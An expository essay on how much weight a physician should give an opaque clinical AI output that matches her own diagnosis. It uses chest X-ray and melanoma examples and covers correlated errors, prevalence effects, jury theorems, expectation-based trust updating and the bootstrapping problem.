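# When to accept a black-box clinical AI output that matches the physician's expectation

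## Opaque clinical models and what it means to accept their output

A black-box (or opaque) clinical model is a computer program that turns patient data into a diagnosis, risk estimate or treatment suggestion in a way that its users, and often its makers, cannot follow. Physicians have usually formed their own opinion before they see the output, and the two often match. How much weight this match deserves is a question of both statistics and medical ethics, and it arises in routine practice.

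Suppose an emergency physician is seeing a 68-year-old with a cough, a mild fever and pain on breathing in. The chest X-ray shows a shadow low in the right lung, and she thinks of pneumonia. The hospital's image classifier, which runs on every chest X-ray, returns only "pneumonia" and a score of 0.91. She can start antibiotics and send the patient home. She can also ask the on-call radiologist to look at the X-ray, or order a CT scan, because a clot in the arteries of the lung (a pulmonary embolism) sometimes looks much the same on an X-ray and antibiotics don't treat it. Accepting the output means acting on it without seeking further evidence, in this case by starting antibiotics and sending the patient home.

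Software that reads medical images makes up most of what the American regulator has let onto the market. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations of AI-enabled devices by the US Food and Drug Administration up to the end of 2025, 331 of them in that last year, and radiology took 77.5 percent of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025. An authorisation, as they point out, does not show that anybody uses the device. For use there is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), in which 72 percent of the US physicians who answered the question worked with at least one AI application, 39 percent had AI summarise research and standards of care (a typical job for a language model), and 17 percent used it to assist with diagnosis. (The survey's headline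 figure of 81 percent also takes in physicians who did not know which AI tools their practice had.)

### Where the opacity comes from

*How the machine thinks*, a 2016 article on automated classification and ranking, distinguishes three reasons a model may be a black box: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the nature and scale of machine learning. The distinction matters to the physician with the chest film because the remedy depends on the reason, and one of the three may have no remedy.

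The simplest form of opacity is secrecy. The manufacturer may refuse to publish how the classifier works, the films it was trained on or its test results. Someone at the company could then answer questions that the physician cannot, and a law or purchasing contract could require them to.

A model may also remain opaque to a physician after its manufacturer publishes everything about it, because she never learned to read code or judge a statistical model. Training would help, but physicians have had little of it. In the American Medical Association survey, 27 percent had received no AI training from any source, and only 11 percent of the rest said they had received a lot.

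A model can be too complex to understand even when the company has disclosed everything and the reader is an engineer. A chest film enters a deep neural network as a grid of brightness values. The network multiplies and adds these values through many layers, using millions of numbers (weights) that a training procedure gradually adjusted until the outputs fitted the labels on the training films. Anybody with access can print out the weights, but none of them stands for "shadow" or "fluid", and no human can hold enough of them in mind to say why the network classified this film as pneumonia. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls a model opaque when it is so complex that people cannot comprehend why a given input produced a given output.

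Users can trace the logic of some models from input to result. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, give decision trees and linear regression as examples. A risk score that adds one point for age over 65 and two for low blood pressure is also traceable. Other risk scores are as opaque as any image classifier. The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial product for the operating theatre, predicts a fall in blood pressure from the shape of the arterial pressure wave. Its variables were selected from millions of candidates, both single variables and combinations, and Abgrall and colleagues note that its output has no straightforward physiological explanation.

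What might complexity hide? The same review retells two cases. One model predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large set of recorded variables, and a closer look revealed that a visit from a priest was among its strong predictors. Some models for spotting COVID pneumonia on X-rays relied on how the patient was positioned, or on the letter "R" that radiographers place on the film to mark the right side. Such a model can be correct again and again in the hospital where it learned and then fail in one that places its letters differently. Researchers did uncover these shortcuts, so the opacity was not total. But they did so with time, special tools and access to the model, and they learned about its general habits. The emergency physician has one film and one word, and she cannot tell whether the classifier responded to the shadow or to the letter. (Whether she is owed an explanation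 of each output is a dispute of its own.)

### Relying on a model, believing it and acting on it

Much of the writing on this subject asks whether clinicians should "trust" AI, a word Holm reasonably finds confusing. Philosophers commonly distinguish trust that means only reliance, as on a thermometer, from trust placed in a person partly because of that person's motives. An opaque model has no motives of the right kind, so clinicians cannot trust it in the second sense, but they can rely on it if somebody has tested it carefully.

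*Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025) reports interviews with people who use AI when they examine moles for melanoma. A few very experienced clinicians consulted the AI for a second opinion when they were undecided, and compared this to fetching a colleague. One general practitioner said it was "just like having another person in the room". Others compared it to a less expert colleague.

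A classifier's agreement gives the physician less to evaluate than a colleague's. A colleague can say what convinced her, or admit that she only glanced at the picture or had already heard the first physician's opinion. With the classifier, the physician has only its track record to go on. If these clinicians consult the model mainly when they are undecided, as they describe, they need its record on hard cases, because its average over all cases may overstate its performance on those.

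A model's good record does not settle whether to act on its output. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Ganapini, 2021), a summary of a paper by the philosophers Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma, distinguishes believing a source's claims (doxastic trust) from treating them as a sufficient reason for a decision (pragmatic trust). Durán and Jongsma hold that researchers may be justified in believing a model's results when they come from a reliable process, one that gives correct results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. They also hold that physicians should not follow even a reliable model's recommendations without further assessment.

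A physician may be entitled to believe the output without being justified in acting on it. In Ganapini's reading, this is partly because the decision to act also depends on what is at stake. Suppose the emergency physician is 90 percent sure of pneumonia. If the remaining 10 percent is mostly bronchitis, she can reasonably prescribe and move on. If most of it is a clot that could kill the patient within days, she should probably order the scan, even though she is just as sure of pneumonia. She might also give antibiotics when she is only 50 percent sure, if a short course carries little risk and delay carries a lot.

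A medical decision also depends on the patient's values. Holm imagines a patient, Hannah, who would find a certain treatment very bad because it would end an activity she cares about. Accuracy figures do not include that information, so he argues that an output cannot by itself determine a medical decision, however reliable the model. A matching output may give the physician reason to be surer of her diagnosis, but it does not affect how much harm a mistake would do.

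### Measuring whether a model is right

To establish that a model is reliable, we have to compare its outputs with the truth or the closest available substitute, called the reference standard. For a mole, the reference standard is a biopsy. For a shadow on the lung, it might be a CT scan read by several radiologists. The reference standard can also be wrong, and its errors affect every figure calculated from it.

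In an invented test, a classifier reads the chest films of 1,000 patients. By the reference standard, 100 of them have pneumonia, so the prevalence (the share of the group with the disease) is 10 percent. The classifier flags 90 of those 100, so its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it flags) is 90 percent. It clears 810 of the 900 patients without pneumonia, so its specificity (the share of disease-free patients it clears) is also 90 percent.

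Although the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent, half of its pneumonia results in this group are wrong, because it flagged 90 patients with the disease and another 90 without it. In a ward where 500 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the classifier would, with the same sensitivity and specificity, flag 450 patients correctly and 50 wrongly, so nine in ten of its pneumonia results would be right. The physician also cannot read the network's score of 0.91 as a 91 percent chance of pneumonia unless somebody has checked such scores against outcomes in patients like hers.

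### Four combinations, two of which look alike

Once there is a reference standard, each case falls into one of four combinations, depending on whether the physician and the model are each right or wrong. The names for these combinations come largely from work by Rikard Rosenbacke, whose doctoral thesis, Rosenbacke (2025), maps the errors that can follow. In a true conflict, the model is right and the physician is wrong, and she makes an error if she disregards its output. In a false conflict, she is right and the model is wrong, and she makes an error if she adopts its output. In a false confirmation, both are wrong and the model's output appears to confirm her judgement. In a true confirmation, both are right.

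There are counts for all four. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to*, a response to Rosenbacke and two co-authors, went back to an experiment in which 109 physicians had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The physicians first gave a diagnosis unaided and later saw the output of a classifier, along with an explanation of it. Sorted by the unaided diagnosis, the 1,508 cases fall out like this:

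| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | True confirmation (match): 853 | True conflict: 359 |
| **Model wrong** | False conflict: 146 | False confirmation (match): 150 |

The matches are the 853 and the 150, or 1,003 cases in all, and in 15 percent of them physician and model had agreed on the wrong answer. In 131 of those 150 the physician then kept the wrong diagnosis. (In the other 19 the physician switched away from an answer that the model shared, and so ended up right. More oddly, in 58 of the 853 cases where both were right, the physician abandoned the correct diagnosis after seeing the model agree with it.)

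The 15 percent figure comes from those lesions, those physicians and a classifier from 2024, and another clinic with a newer model would get a different figure. The rate also varied between physicians in the experiment. For the 15 whom Wies and colleagues classed as the best, 13 of 166 matches were wrong (about 8 percent), compared with 41 of 144 (28 percent) for the 20 they classed as the worst, with the same classifier. Part of this gap is an artefact, because the grouping was based on accuracy in the same experiment and so put the physicians with the most errors together. Still, a match with a weak diagnostician is more likely to be wrong than a match with a strong one, and Wies and colleagues acknowledge that a physician's relative performance is hard to judge in a working clinic.

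The table allows only two possible answers, unlike most of medicine, so a physician and a model that are both wrong must agree. In the emergency department, the possible diagnoses include pneumonia, a clot, a tumour and heart failure, so some double errors will show up as disagreements. When both make the same error, their agreement will look like confirmation. The shadow, the physician's impression and the model's "pneumonia, 0.91" are the same whether the patient has pneumonia or a clot that both have missed.

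When the physician and the model disagree, she knows that at least one of them is wrong, and researchers have written about what to do next. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma distinguish deferring to the model, overruling it and asking for a second human opinion. When the two agree, she has no such warning, and nobody is likely to order the scan that would expose an error because everyone is satisfied. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, describe false confirmations as "exceedingly difficult to detect" and compare them to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. They trace a disagreement among ethicists to this problem. Kempt and Nagel would let AI serve as the second opinion unless it diverges significantly from the physician's view, whereas Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether the AI agrees or not. Which side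 is right depends heavily on how often false confirmation happens and how much harm it does.

Sending every output that matches the physician's expectation to a colleague would use up much of the time the model was supposed to save, but accepting every match would let through all the errors that the physician and the model share. To do better than either, the physician needs information beyond the agreement itself to distinguish good matches from bad ones.

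## How much a matching output raises the probability of a diagnosis

How much a match raises the probability of a diagnosis depends on the physician's accuracy, the model's accuracy, and how often both are wrong about the same patients. A validation study measures the model's accuracy, and the physician may roughly know her own. But she can't work out from those two figures how many errors she and the model share, and depending on that number, a match can be strong confirmation or none at all.

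### A formula for two possible answers

Suppose a diagnosis has only two possible answers, melanoma or harmless mole. The physician is right in a share d of cases and the model in a share a. If whether one is right were independent of whether the other is, both would be right in a share ad of cases. The actual share is ad + c, where c is the covariance and may be positive or negative.

Subtraction gives the other three combinations. For instance, the model is right in a fraction a of all cases, and both the model and the physician are right in a fraction ad + c, so only the model is right in a fraction a(1 − d) − c.

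| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | ad + c | a(1 − d) − c |
| **Model wrong** | d(1 − a) − c | (1 − a)(1 − d) + c |

With two possible answers, physician and model match whenever both are right or both are wrong. To get the probability that a matching answer is right, we divide the share of cases in which both are right by the share in which they match:

> (ad + c) / (ad + (1 − a)(1 − d) + 2c)

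The numerator is the true confirmations. The denominator is the true confirmations plus the false confirmations, (1 − a)(1 − d) + c, so c appears there twice.

When c is zero, the physician's and the model's errors are statistically independent, so learning that the physician is right about a case does not change the probability that the model is right about it. When c is positive, they tend to be wrong about the same cases. A positive c adds the same amount to the share of cases where both are right and to the share where both are wrong, but the second share is normally much smaller, so it grows by a far larger proportion.

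Take a physician and a model who are each right in 90 of 100 cases. If c is zero, both are right in 81 cases and both wrong in 1, so 98.8 percent of matches are right. With c at 0.03, the numbers are 84 and 4, and the figure falls to 95.5 percent. With c at 0.09, the highest value these accuracies allow, they are right together in 90 cases and wrong together in 10. A match is then right 90 percent of the time, which is what the physician had before she looked at the model. (A negative c is also possible. A model that was strong on exactly the cases where physicians are weak would make a match worth more than independence does.)

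### The melanoma experiment

The reply by Wies and colleagues gives enough counts from the melanoma experiment to calculate c. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. They drew 196 images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles, all confirmed by biopsy. They split the clinicians into 14 groups and gave each group 14 of the images, seven of each kind, with one shown twice. Between July and October 2022, the clinicians diagnosed these images without AI. After a break of at least two weeks, they saw the classifier's diagnoses of the same lesions. The value of a match depends on the clinicians' first, unaided diagnoses, not on what they later did with the classifier's advice.

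The physician and the model were both right in 853 of the 1,508 readings in the earlier table, and both wrong in 150. Wies and colleagues report the model's accuracy as 80.4 percent. We calculated the other figures here from their counts.

The physicians were right in 999 readings, or 66.2 percent. If their errors had been independent of the model's, both would have been right in about 803 readings and both wrong in about 100, so 88.9 percent of the matching answers would have been right. Each count was actually 50 higher, which makes c about 0.033, and 85.0 percent of the 1,003 matching answers were right.

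The model alone was right 80.4 percent of the time. If its errors had been independent of the physician's, the physician's agreement would have added 8.5 points, bringing the figure to 88.9 percent. Agreement added only 4.7 points, bringing it to 85.0 percent, because shared errors removed a little under half of the expected gain.

The model was about twice as likely to be wrong when the physician was wrong (29 percent of readings) as when she was right (15 percent). A match therefore multiplied her odds of being right (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) by 2.9. If their errors had been independent, a match would have multiplied those odds by 4.1.

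A match may also raise the probability of a correct diagnosis less for a good diagnostician than for a poor one. The 15 best physicians were wrong in 26 readings, and the model was also wrong in 13 of those (50 percent). The 20 worst were wrong in 145, and the model was also wrong in 41 of those (28 percent). A match therefore raised the probability of being right from 87 to 92 percent for the best group and from 47 to 72 percent for the worst. The likely reason is that strong diagnosticians err mainly on lesions that are hard for anyone, including the model. But 26 readings are few, and the grouping artefact mentioned earlier distorts these figures too.

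The overall value of c is also less certain than it would be if the 1,508 readings were all of different images. Each image was read nearly eight times on average, and the model's answer for an image is the same for every physician. The model's errors therefore come from only about 40 images, and a single misleading image could produce several false confirmations. A different set of 196 lesions might give a noticeably different c.

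### Working separately does not make errors independent

In the table from Wies and colleagues, the model's error rate differed according to whether the physician was right or wrong. The correctness of the physicians and that of the AI were therefore not independent, although Wies and colleagues write that they "are independent" because the physicians gave their first diagnosis without AI advice.

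The procedure did ensure that neither opinion influenced the other. This is causal independence, which is easily confused with statistical independence. The confusion is discussed at length in the literature on jury theorems, which concern when a group judges better than one person. In the oldest, Condorcet's from 1785, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows, provided that each voter is more likely right than wrong and that their being right is statistically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it "a tempting mistake" to think that votes are statistically independent just because they do not affect one another. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying each other, but if a lying witness has misled one of them, he has probably misled the rest.

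In the melanoma experiment, the shared evidence is an image rather than a witness. Some melanomas look like harmless moles. A dermatologist who sees a picture of one in July will probably call it harmless, and so will a classifier that processes the same picture in November, without any contact between them. The classifier's makers had also trained it on features that dermatologists marked, so the two have that in common as well. The encyclopedia also lists shared concepts, shared methods, and distractions such as noise or heat as common causes, and notes that the resulting correlations are usually positive.

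Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's assumption requires the last common cause of all the votes to be the fact itself, guilt or innocence. In courtrooms, and in many expert panels, the last common cause is a body of evidence that everybody has seen. More jurors then add more interpretations of that evidence without improving the evidence itself. In a version of the theorem that allows for this, also set out in the encyclopedia, the majority's reliability levels off below certainty, at roughly the probability that the evidence points the right way.

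The emergency physician and the classifier have both looked at the same chest film. If a clot has produced a shadow that looks like pneumonia, their agreement mostly confirms that the film looks like pneumonia, which she already knew. A CT scan would be new evidence. But even separate tests can be unreliable for the same reason. In the encyclopedia's example, several doctors each run their own virus test on one patient, and something in the patient's physiology could make all the tests unreliable.

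We can also think of the dependence as copying. In a classical model in this literature, each voter adopts the judgement of an "opinion leader" with some probability. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates this model into covariance and the correlation coefficient, which is the covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In the melanoma experiment the coefficient is about 0.18. Assuming the leader, physician and AI model are equally accurate, this correlation would arise if the physician and AI model each copied the leader in 42 percent of cases and judged for themselves in the rest (0.42 squared is 0.18). The leader could be a textbook picture of what melanoma looks like rather than a person.

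Errors in the reference standard may account for some of the measured c. If a biopsy report mislabels a harmless mole as a melanoma, and the physician and model both correctly classify it as harmless, the table records both as wrong. Eight experts who reviewed 792 suspected melanomas for *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025) were unanimous on only 424. Their disagreement is not an error rate for the 196 images in the experiment, which nobody seems to know. If 5 percent of those images were mislabeled at random, that alone would produce a c of about 0.012, a third of the measured value, and 10 percent would produce more than four fifths of it. The physicians and the classifier may therefore share fewer real errors than the table suggests.

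The opposite can happen when the reference standard is a panel of experts reading the same images. If an image misleads the panel as well, the study counts a shared error as a true confirmation and underestimates c. So before relying on a published rate of false confirmation, it is worth checking whether the reference standard used evidence that the physician and the model lacked.

The table is coming into wider use. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a 2026 lung cancer study, sorts oncologists' decisions by the same scheme, separately for experts and non-experts. A hospital can use counts of this kind to calculate c for its own physicians and model, which it can't do from accuracy figures alone.

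### When the disease is rare

The formula gives one figure for all matches, but a match on "disease" can be far less reliable than a match on "no disease". A physician usually wants to know how reliable the match in front of her is.

Suppose 1 percent of patients have a disease, and the physician and model each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent. Each is then right in 90 percent of cases, and if their errors are independent, the formula again gives 98.8 percent. Among 10,000 patients, 100 have the disease, and the physician and model both detect it in 81 of them. Of the 9,900 without it, each wrongly flags 10 percent, and both wrongly flag 1 percent, or 99 people. They therefore agree on "disease" in 180 patients, of whom 81, or 45 percent, have it.

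The 98.8 percent figure is also correct. It is an average over all 8,200 matches, and 8,020 of those are matches on "no disease", which is nearly always right because nearly everybody is healthy.

Now suppose that physician and model always err on the same patients. They agree on "disease" in 90 patients who have it and in 990 who do not, so the match is right in 8 percent of cases. The physician's opinion alone would have been right just as often. A middle case shows how quickly the value goes. Here the errors have the correlation of the melanoma experiment, 0.18, among the sick and the healthy alike (borrowed for illustration, since nobody has measured it for this invented disease):

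| Agreement on "disease", per 10,000 patients | Independent errors | Correlation 0.18 | Always err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 81 | 83 | 90 |
| Disease absent | 99 | 259 | 990 |
| Probability that the match is right | 45% | 24% | 8% |

A fairly weak correlation almost halves the probability of the diagnosis. It hardly changes the number of correct matches, but because the great majority of patients are healthy, it raises the number of healthy patients flagged by both the physician and the AI from 99 to 259.

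Physicians often do this calculation with likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times more probable the finding is if the disease is present than if it is absent. Here it is 90 percent divided by 10 percent, or 9, for both the physician's opinion and the model's output. The odds of disease start at 1 to 99. If the errors are independent, multiplying by 9 twice gives odds of 81 to 99. If the errors always coincide, the model's ratio is 1 once we know the physician's opinion, so the odds stay at 9 to 99. If the errors have a correlation of 0.18, the model's ratio is about 3.5. A physician who multiplies by the ratio in the model's brochure is implicitly assuming that its errors are independent of hers.

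"Independent" has a narrower meaning in this example than before. It means that the two opinions are unrelated among patients with the disease, and also among patients without it. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independence and argue that the right one depends on circumstances such as the evidence people share. In the melanoma figures, if both the physicians and the classifier were more accurate on harmless moles than on melanomas, c would be positive even if their errors were unrelated within each group. The published counts do not separate melanomas from moles, so they don't show how much of c arises this way.

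The probability of a diagnosis after a match depends on prevalence, as it does after a single output. Half the lesions in the melanoma experiment were melanomas, so the 85.0 percent would not apply in a clinic where melanomas are much rarer.

In the example, more than 99.8 percent of matches on "no disease" are right, whether the physician and model err independently or always err together. But together they miss 1 of the 100 sick patients if their errors are independent and 10 if they always err together.

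### When there are many possible diagnoses

When many diagnoses are possible, the physician and the AI are sometimes both wrong but name different diagnoses. In the formula, this means multiplying the both-wrong share by s, the fraction of double errors in which they name the same wrong diagnosis. In the melanoma experiment, s had to be 1. If the same counts had come from an open-ended task with s equal to 0.1, only 15 of the 150 double errors would have been matches, and 98.3 percent of all matches would have been right.

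Agreement between two poor diagnosticians can be quite informative. Suppose each is right 40 percent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over ten wrong diagnoses, 6 percent each. If they judge independently, they agree on the right answer in 16 percent of cases and on a wrong answer in 3.6 percent, so 82 percent of their matches are right. List and Goodin's jury theorem, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers this situation for large groups. The most popular answer becomes reliable if each independent voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any single wrong one, even if each is right less than half the time.

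The emergency physician's case may not meet that condition. Among patients whose clot looks like pneumonia on the X-ray, suppose the physician and the model each diagnose a clot 40 percent of the time and pneumonia 50 percent, with the other 10 percent spread over nine other diagnoses. When they agree, they are right only 39 percent of the time. Matches can therefore be unreliable even when there are many possible diagnoses, if one wrong diagnosis is the obvious one.

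*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models from 2023 and 2024 on 2,133 written cases. Both could name any diagnosis, and the medical dictionary used to match their answers lists more than 83,000 disorders. When a physician's and a model's first diagnoses were both wrong, they matched less often than they did overall. Two models that were both wrong agreed considerably more often than a physician and a model that were both wrong.

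Their figures also show that physicians and models tended to miss the same cases. Physicians included the correct diagnosis somewhere in their list in 51 percent of all cases, but in only 30 to 38 percent of the cases that a given model had missed. So c was positive here too, at least by this looser measure of being right, and a match was informative because the wrong answers were scattered across different diagnoses. Zöller and colleagues warn that the platform's editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value, so common and straightforward cases may be under-represented.

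Residents and language models also tended to make errors on the same questions in obstetrics and gynaecology. In 2025, *The PERFORM Study* gave both groups the same clinical scenarios and found a correlation of 0.67 between the error patterns of the residents and those of the three best models. This figure cannot be used directly in the formula, because it compares error patterns across questions rather than individual pairs of answers. But it does make c = 0 an implausible starting assumption for this kind of model.

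Newer models are more accurate, which raises the value of a match, but they may also share more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for accurate models, and highest when both were accurate. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. This comparison doesn't show whether accurate models also share more errors with physicians, though the figures for the best physicians in the melanoma experiment suggest they might.

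Results from outside medicine suggest that a physician who is unsure of a match would gain little by putting the case to a second model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. If s were 0.87 in the melanoma counts, 86.7 percent of matches would be right, hardly better than with two possible answers.

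A third opinion also makes the arithmetic less certain. For two parties and two possible answers, the two accuracies and c are enough to calculate how likely a shared answer is to be right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) explains, in its review of earlier work, that groups of three or more with the same pairwise correlations can differ widely in how often the majority is right. Two models might share errors only occasionally, or they might both fail on exactly the cases the physician gets wrong, and the pairwise figures may not show which. When two language models both return her diagnosis, she should probably count them as little more than one opinion.

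## Judging a model by whether it says what the physician expects

To judge how strongly a match supports her diagnosis, a physician needs to know how accurate the model is, and often she doesn't. The hospital may have installed it last month, or the manufacturer may have tested it on patients unlike hers. So she watches whether it gives the diagnoses she would have given, and trusts it more when it does. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, call this expectation-based updating. The alternative is outcome-based updating, which compares a source's past reports with what turned out to be true, as validation does.

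### Updating on the diagnosis and the model together

Physicians have good reason to trust a model more when it says what they expect. Reliable sources mostly report truths, and probable claims are true more often than improbable ones, so a source that makes a probable claim is more likely to be reliable than one that makes an improbable claim. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, lets us revise the probability of the claim and our estimate of the source's reliability in one calculation. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes two versions of this calculation. In Bovens and Hartmann's version, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. In Olsson and Angere's, a source can have any degree of reliability, down to always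 being wrong.

Suppose the emergency physician is 80 percent sure of pneumonia before she sees the output, and the classifier can only answer "pneumonia" or "not pneumonia". The classifier is either good (right 90 percent of the time) or useless (right 50 percent of the time, like a coin), and she gives the two possibilities even odds. Its errors are independent of hers. In 100 such situations, she should expect this:

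| | Good classifier | Useless classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Match, physician right | 36 | 20 |
| Match, physician wrong | 1 | 5 |
| Mismatch, physician right | 4 | 20 |
| Mismatch, physician wrong | 9 | 5 |

The output matches her diagnosis in 62 situations, and the classifier is good in 37 of those, so a match raises the probability that it is good from 50 to 60 percent. The classifier is good in only 13 of the 38 mismatches, so a mismatch lowers that probability to 34 percent. Her confidence in pneumonia also changes. It rises to 90 percent after a match (56 of 62) and falls to 63 percent after a mismatch (24 of 38).

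For other figures, let p be the probability that the physician is right and a the accuracy of a good model. With even odds between good and useless:

> Probability that the model is good after a match = m / (m + 0.5), where m = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

Here m is how often a good model matches the physician, and 0.5 is how often a useless one does.

p should be how often she is right when she feels 80 percent sure. If she is right only 60 percent of the time, m falls from 0.74 to 0.58, and a match warrants only 54 percent confidence in the model. If she were no better than a coin, she would learn nothing about the model from a match. If she were certain of the diagnosis, a single match would raise her confidence in the model only to 64 percent. The cases that test the model best are therefore the ones where she needs it least, and a model that gets every obvious pneumonia right may still do badly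 on the doubtful films.

If physicians judge a model by whether it says what they expect, those who overrate themselves will overrate models that agree with them. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) describes a mathematical model of agents who learn how accurate their sources are by comparing reports with their own reasoning. In that model, small biases in the agents' reasoning can cause large differences in which sources they trust, and the agents may also become overconfident in their own reasoning.

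People seem to revise their trust in this way without being taught to. Collins and colleagues asked 131 people to rate the reliability of a source, such as a nurse or a drug addict, from 0 to 10, both before and after reading a claim the source had made. Expected claims, such as that drinking plenty of fluids is good for a severe cough, raised the rating by about 0.45 points, while unexpected ones, such as that Valium is good for it, lowered the rating by about 1.1. When they repeated the experiment with 79 people recruited online, expected claims again raised the rating by about half a point, but the effect of unexpected claims was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

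### A long run of matches

One match is weak evidence that the classifier is good, but repeated matches are stronger. If the classifier matches ten of the physician's diagnoses in a row, and she was 80 percent sure of each, she should be 98 percent sure that it is good. If she is right only 60 percent of the time, the same ten matches should make her only 82 percent sure.

Ten matches out of ten should also make her a little suspicious. A good classifier would match an 80 percent accurate physician only 74 percent of the time, because it should be right in most of the cases she gets wrong, so she should expect some disagreement from a model that could teach her something. Suppose she allows a third possibility, that the classifier always gives the answer she would give, mistakes included. If she initially assigns a 10 percent probability to this and 45 percent each to the classifier being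 good and being useless, ten straight matches leave her 82 percent sure that it merely reproduces her answers and 18 percent sure that it is good.

Expectation-based updating also performed poorly in simulations by Hahn and colleagues. Their simulated agent received ten reports from one source about a single claim and revised its trust in the source after each report. On average, its final beliefs were about as accurate as those of an agent whose trust never changed. An agent that began by mildly trusting a source that was usually wrong could not discover that the source was unreliable, because the false reports agreed with each other and with what the agent had come to believe. A physician has an advantage over this agent because she forms a new opinion about each patient, which she can compare with the model's output. But she is in much the same position as the agent if she and the model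 make the same mistake on every patient of a certain kind.

### Bootstrapping

The physician's method becomes circular if she counts the model's outputs as evidence of their own correctness. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem. In the standard example, which Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, a driver named Roxanne reads her fuel gauge every day. Each time, she believes that the tank holds whatever the gauge shows, so she concludes that the gauge was right. After many days she decides that the gauge is reliable. The philosopher Barnett describes her as having no other information about the fuel, since she can't see into the tank and doesn't remember whether she filled it recently.

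The example is a problem for reliabilism, the family of views that includes Durán and Jongsma's computational reliabilism. Kallestrup explains in *Bootstrap and rollback* that reliabilists accept that a reliable process can give people knowledge even if they don't know it is reliable. If the gauge is reliable, Roxanne would know the fuel level each day, and she could apparently combine what she learned into knowledge that the gauge works, without ever testing it. Stewart Cohen makes a similar point about someone who tests his colour vision by looking at coloured things. If red objects always looked green to him, there is no reason to think the test would reveal it.

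Unlike Roxanne, the physician has a real, if fallible, check on the output, as long as she first forms her own diagnosis by examining the patient and looking at the film. She can also use the trust she gained in the model from ten earlier patients when she sees the eleventh. This isn't circular, because her ten earlier opinions were about other people, and Bayes' rule allows her to learn about the model from them.

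She can still slip into bootstrapping in several ways. She may record every match as a case the model got right. Ten such entries would make the classifier seem 99.7 percent likely to be good, even if her true accuracy is 60 percent and the matches justify a probability of only 82 percent. Or, like Roxanne, she may have no opinion on a difficult film, adopt the model's answer, and later count that film among its successes.

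She can also count a match twice within one patient. Suppose she takes a second film the next day, and the classifier again returns "pneumonia". (This assumes, generously, that its errors on the two films are unrelated.) If she starts from the 90 percent confidence and 60 percent trust she had after the first match, and treats them as independent, she gets 96 percent for pneumonia. The correct figure is 94 percent, because the two are linked. If she is wrong after the first match, the classifier is probably useless (5 of 6 cases in the table), and a second match from a useless classifier is only another coin toss.

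A mistake that she makes repeatedly does more damage. If she tends to mistake clots for pneumonia and the model does too, each shared error raises her trust in the model. When she next sees a patient with a clot, she will give the model's "pneumonia" extra weight because of her own earlier mistakes, although it will feel like a second opinion. Just as Roxanne needs information about the tank that doesn't come from the gauge, the physician needs outcomes or a reference standard for at least a sample of the cases where she and the model agree.

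### What a match can change

A physician who accepts the model's output only when it matches her diagnosis will never change a diagnosis because of the model. In the melanoma experiment, this rule would have discarded the classifier's output in all 359 readings where the classifier was right and the physician was wrong, almost a quarter of the total.

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves the expected result of a decision. If the physician would do the same thing regardless of the output, the output has no value to her, however accurate it is. Under her rule, a match can be valuable only if it changes something other than the diagnosis, such as whether she orders another test or how soon she starts treatment.

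In the 80 percent case, suppose that a CT scan always settles the diagnosis and that sending a patient home with a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as four scans, counting their radiation, cost and delay. Without the model, the physician does best to treat all 100 patients for pneumonia without scanning. She is wrong about 20 of them, so the total harm equals that of 80 scans. A match doesn't change her plan, so the model can reduce this harm only if she acts on the mismatches, which she was inclined to ignore. If she scans the 38 patients with a mismatch, she is wrong about only 6, and the total falls to 62 (38 scans plus 6 times 4).

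Defenders of the rule can reply that fewer tests and earlier treatment are real benefits, and the same example bears them out if mistakes are more serious. Suppose a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as eight scans. Without the model she should now scan everyone, at a cost of 100 scans. With it, she can skip the scan after a match, and the 62 patients concerned start antibiotics at once. The total is 38 scans plus 6 wrong diagnoses at 8 each, or 86. The model has saved the equivalent of 14 scans without correcting anybody's diagnosis. (It has also caused six wrong diagnoses that scans would have caught, which the saving has to pay for.)

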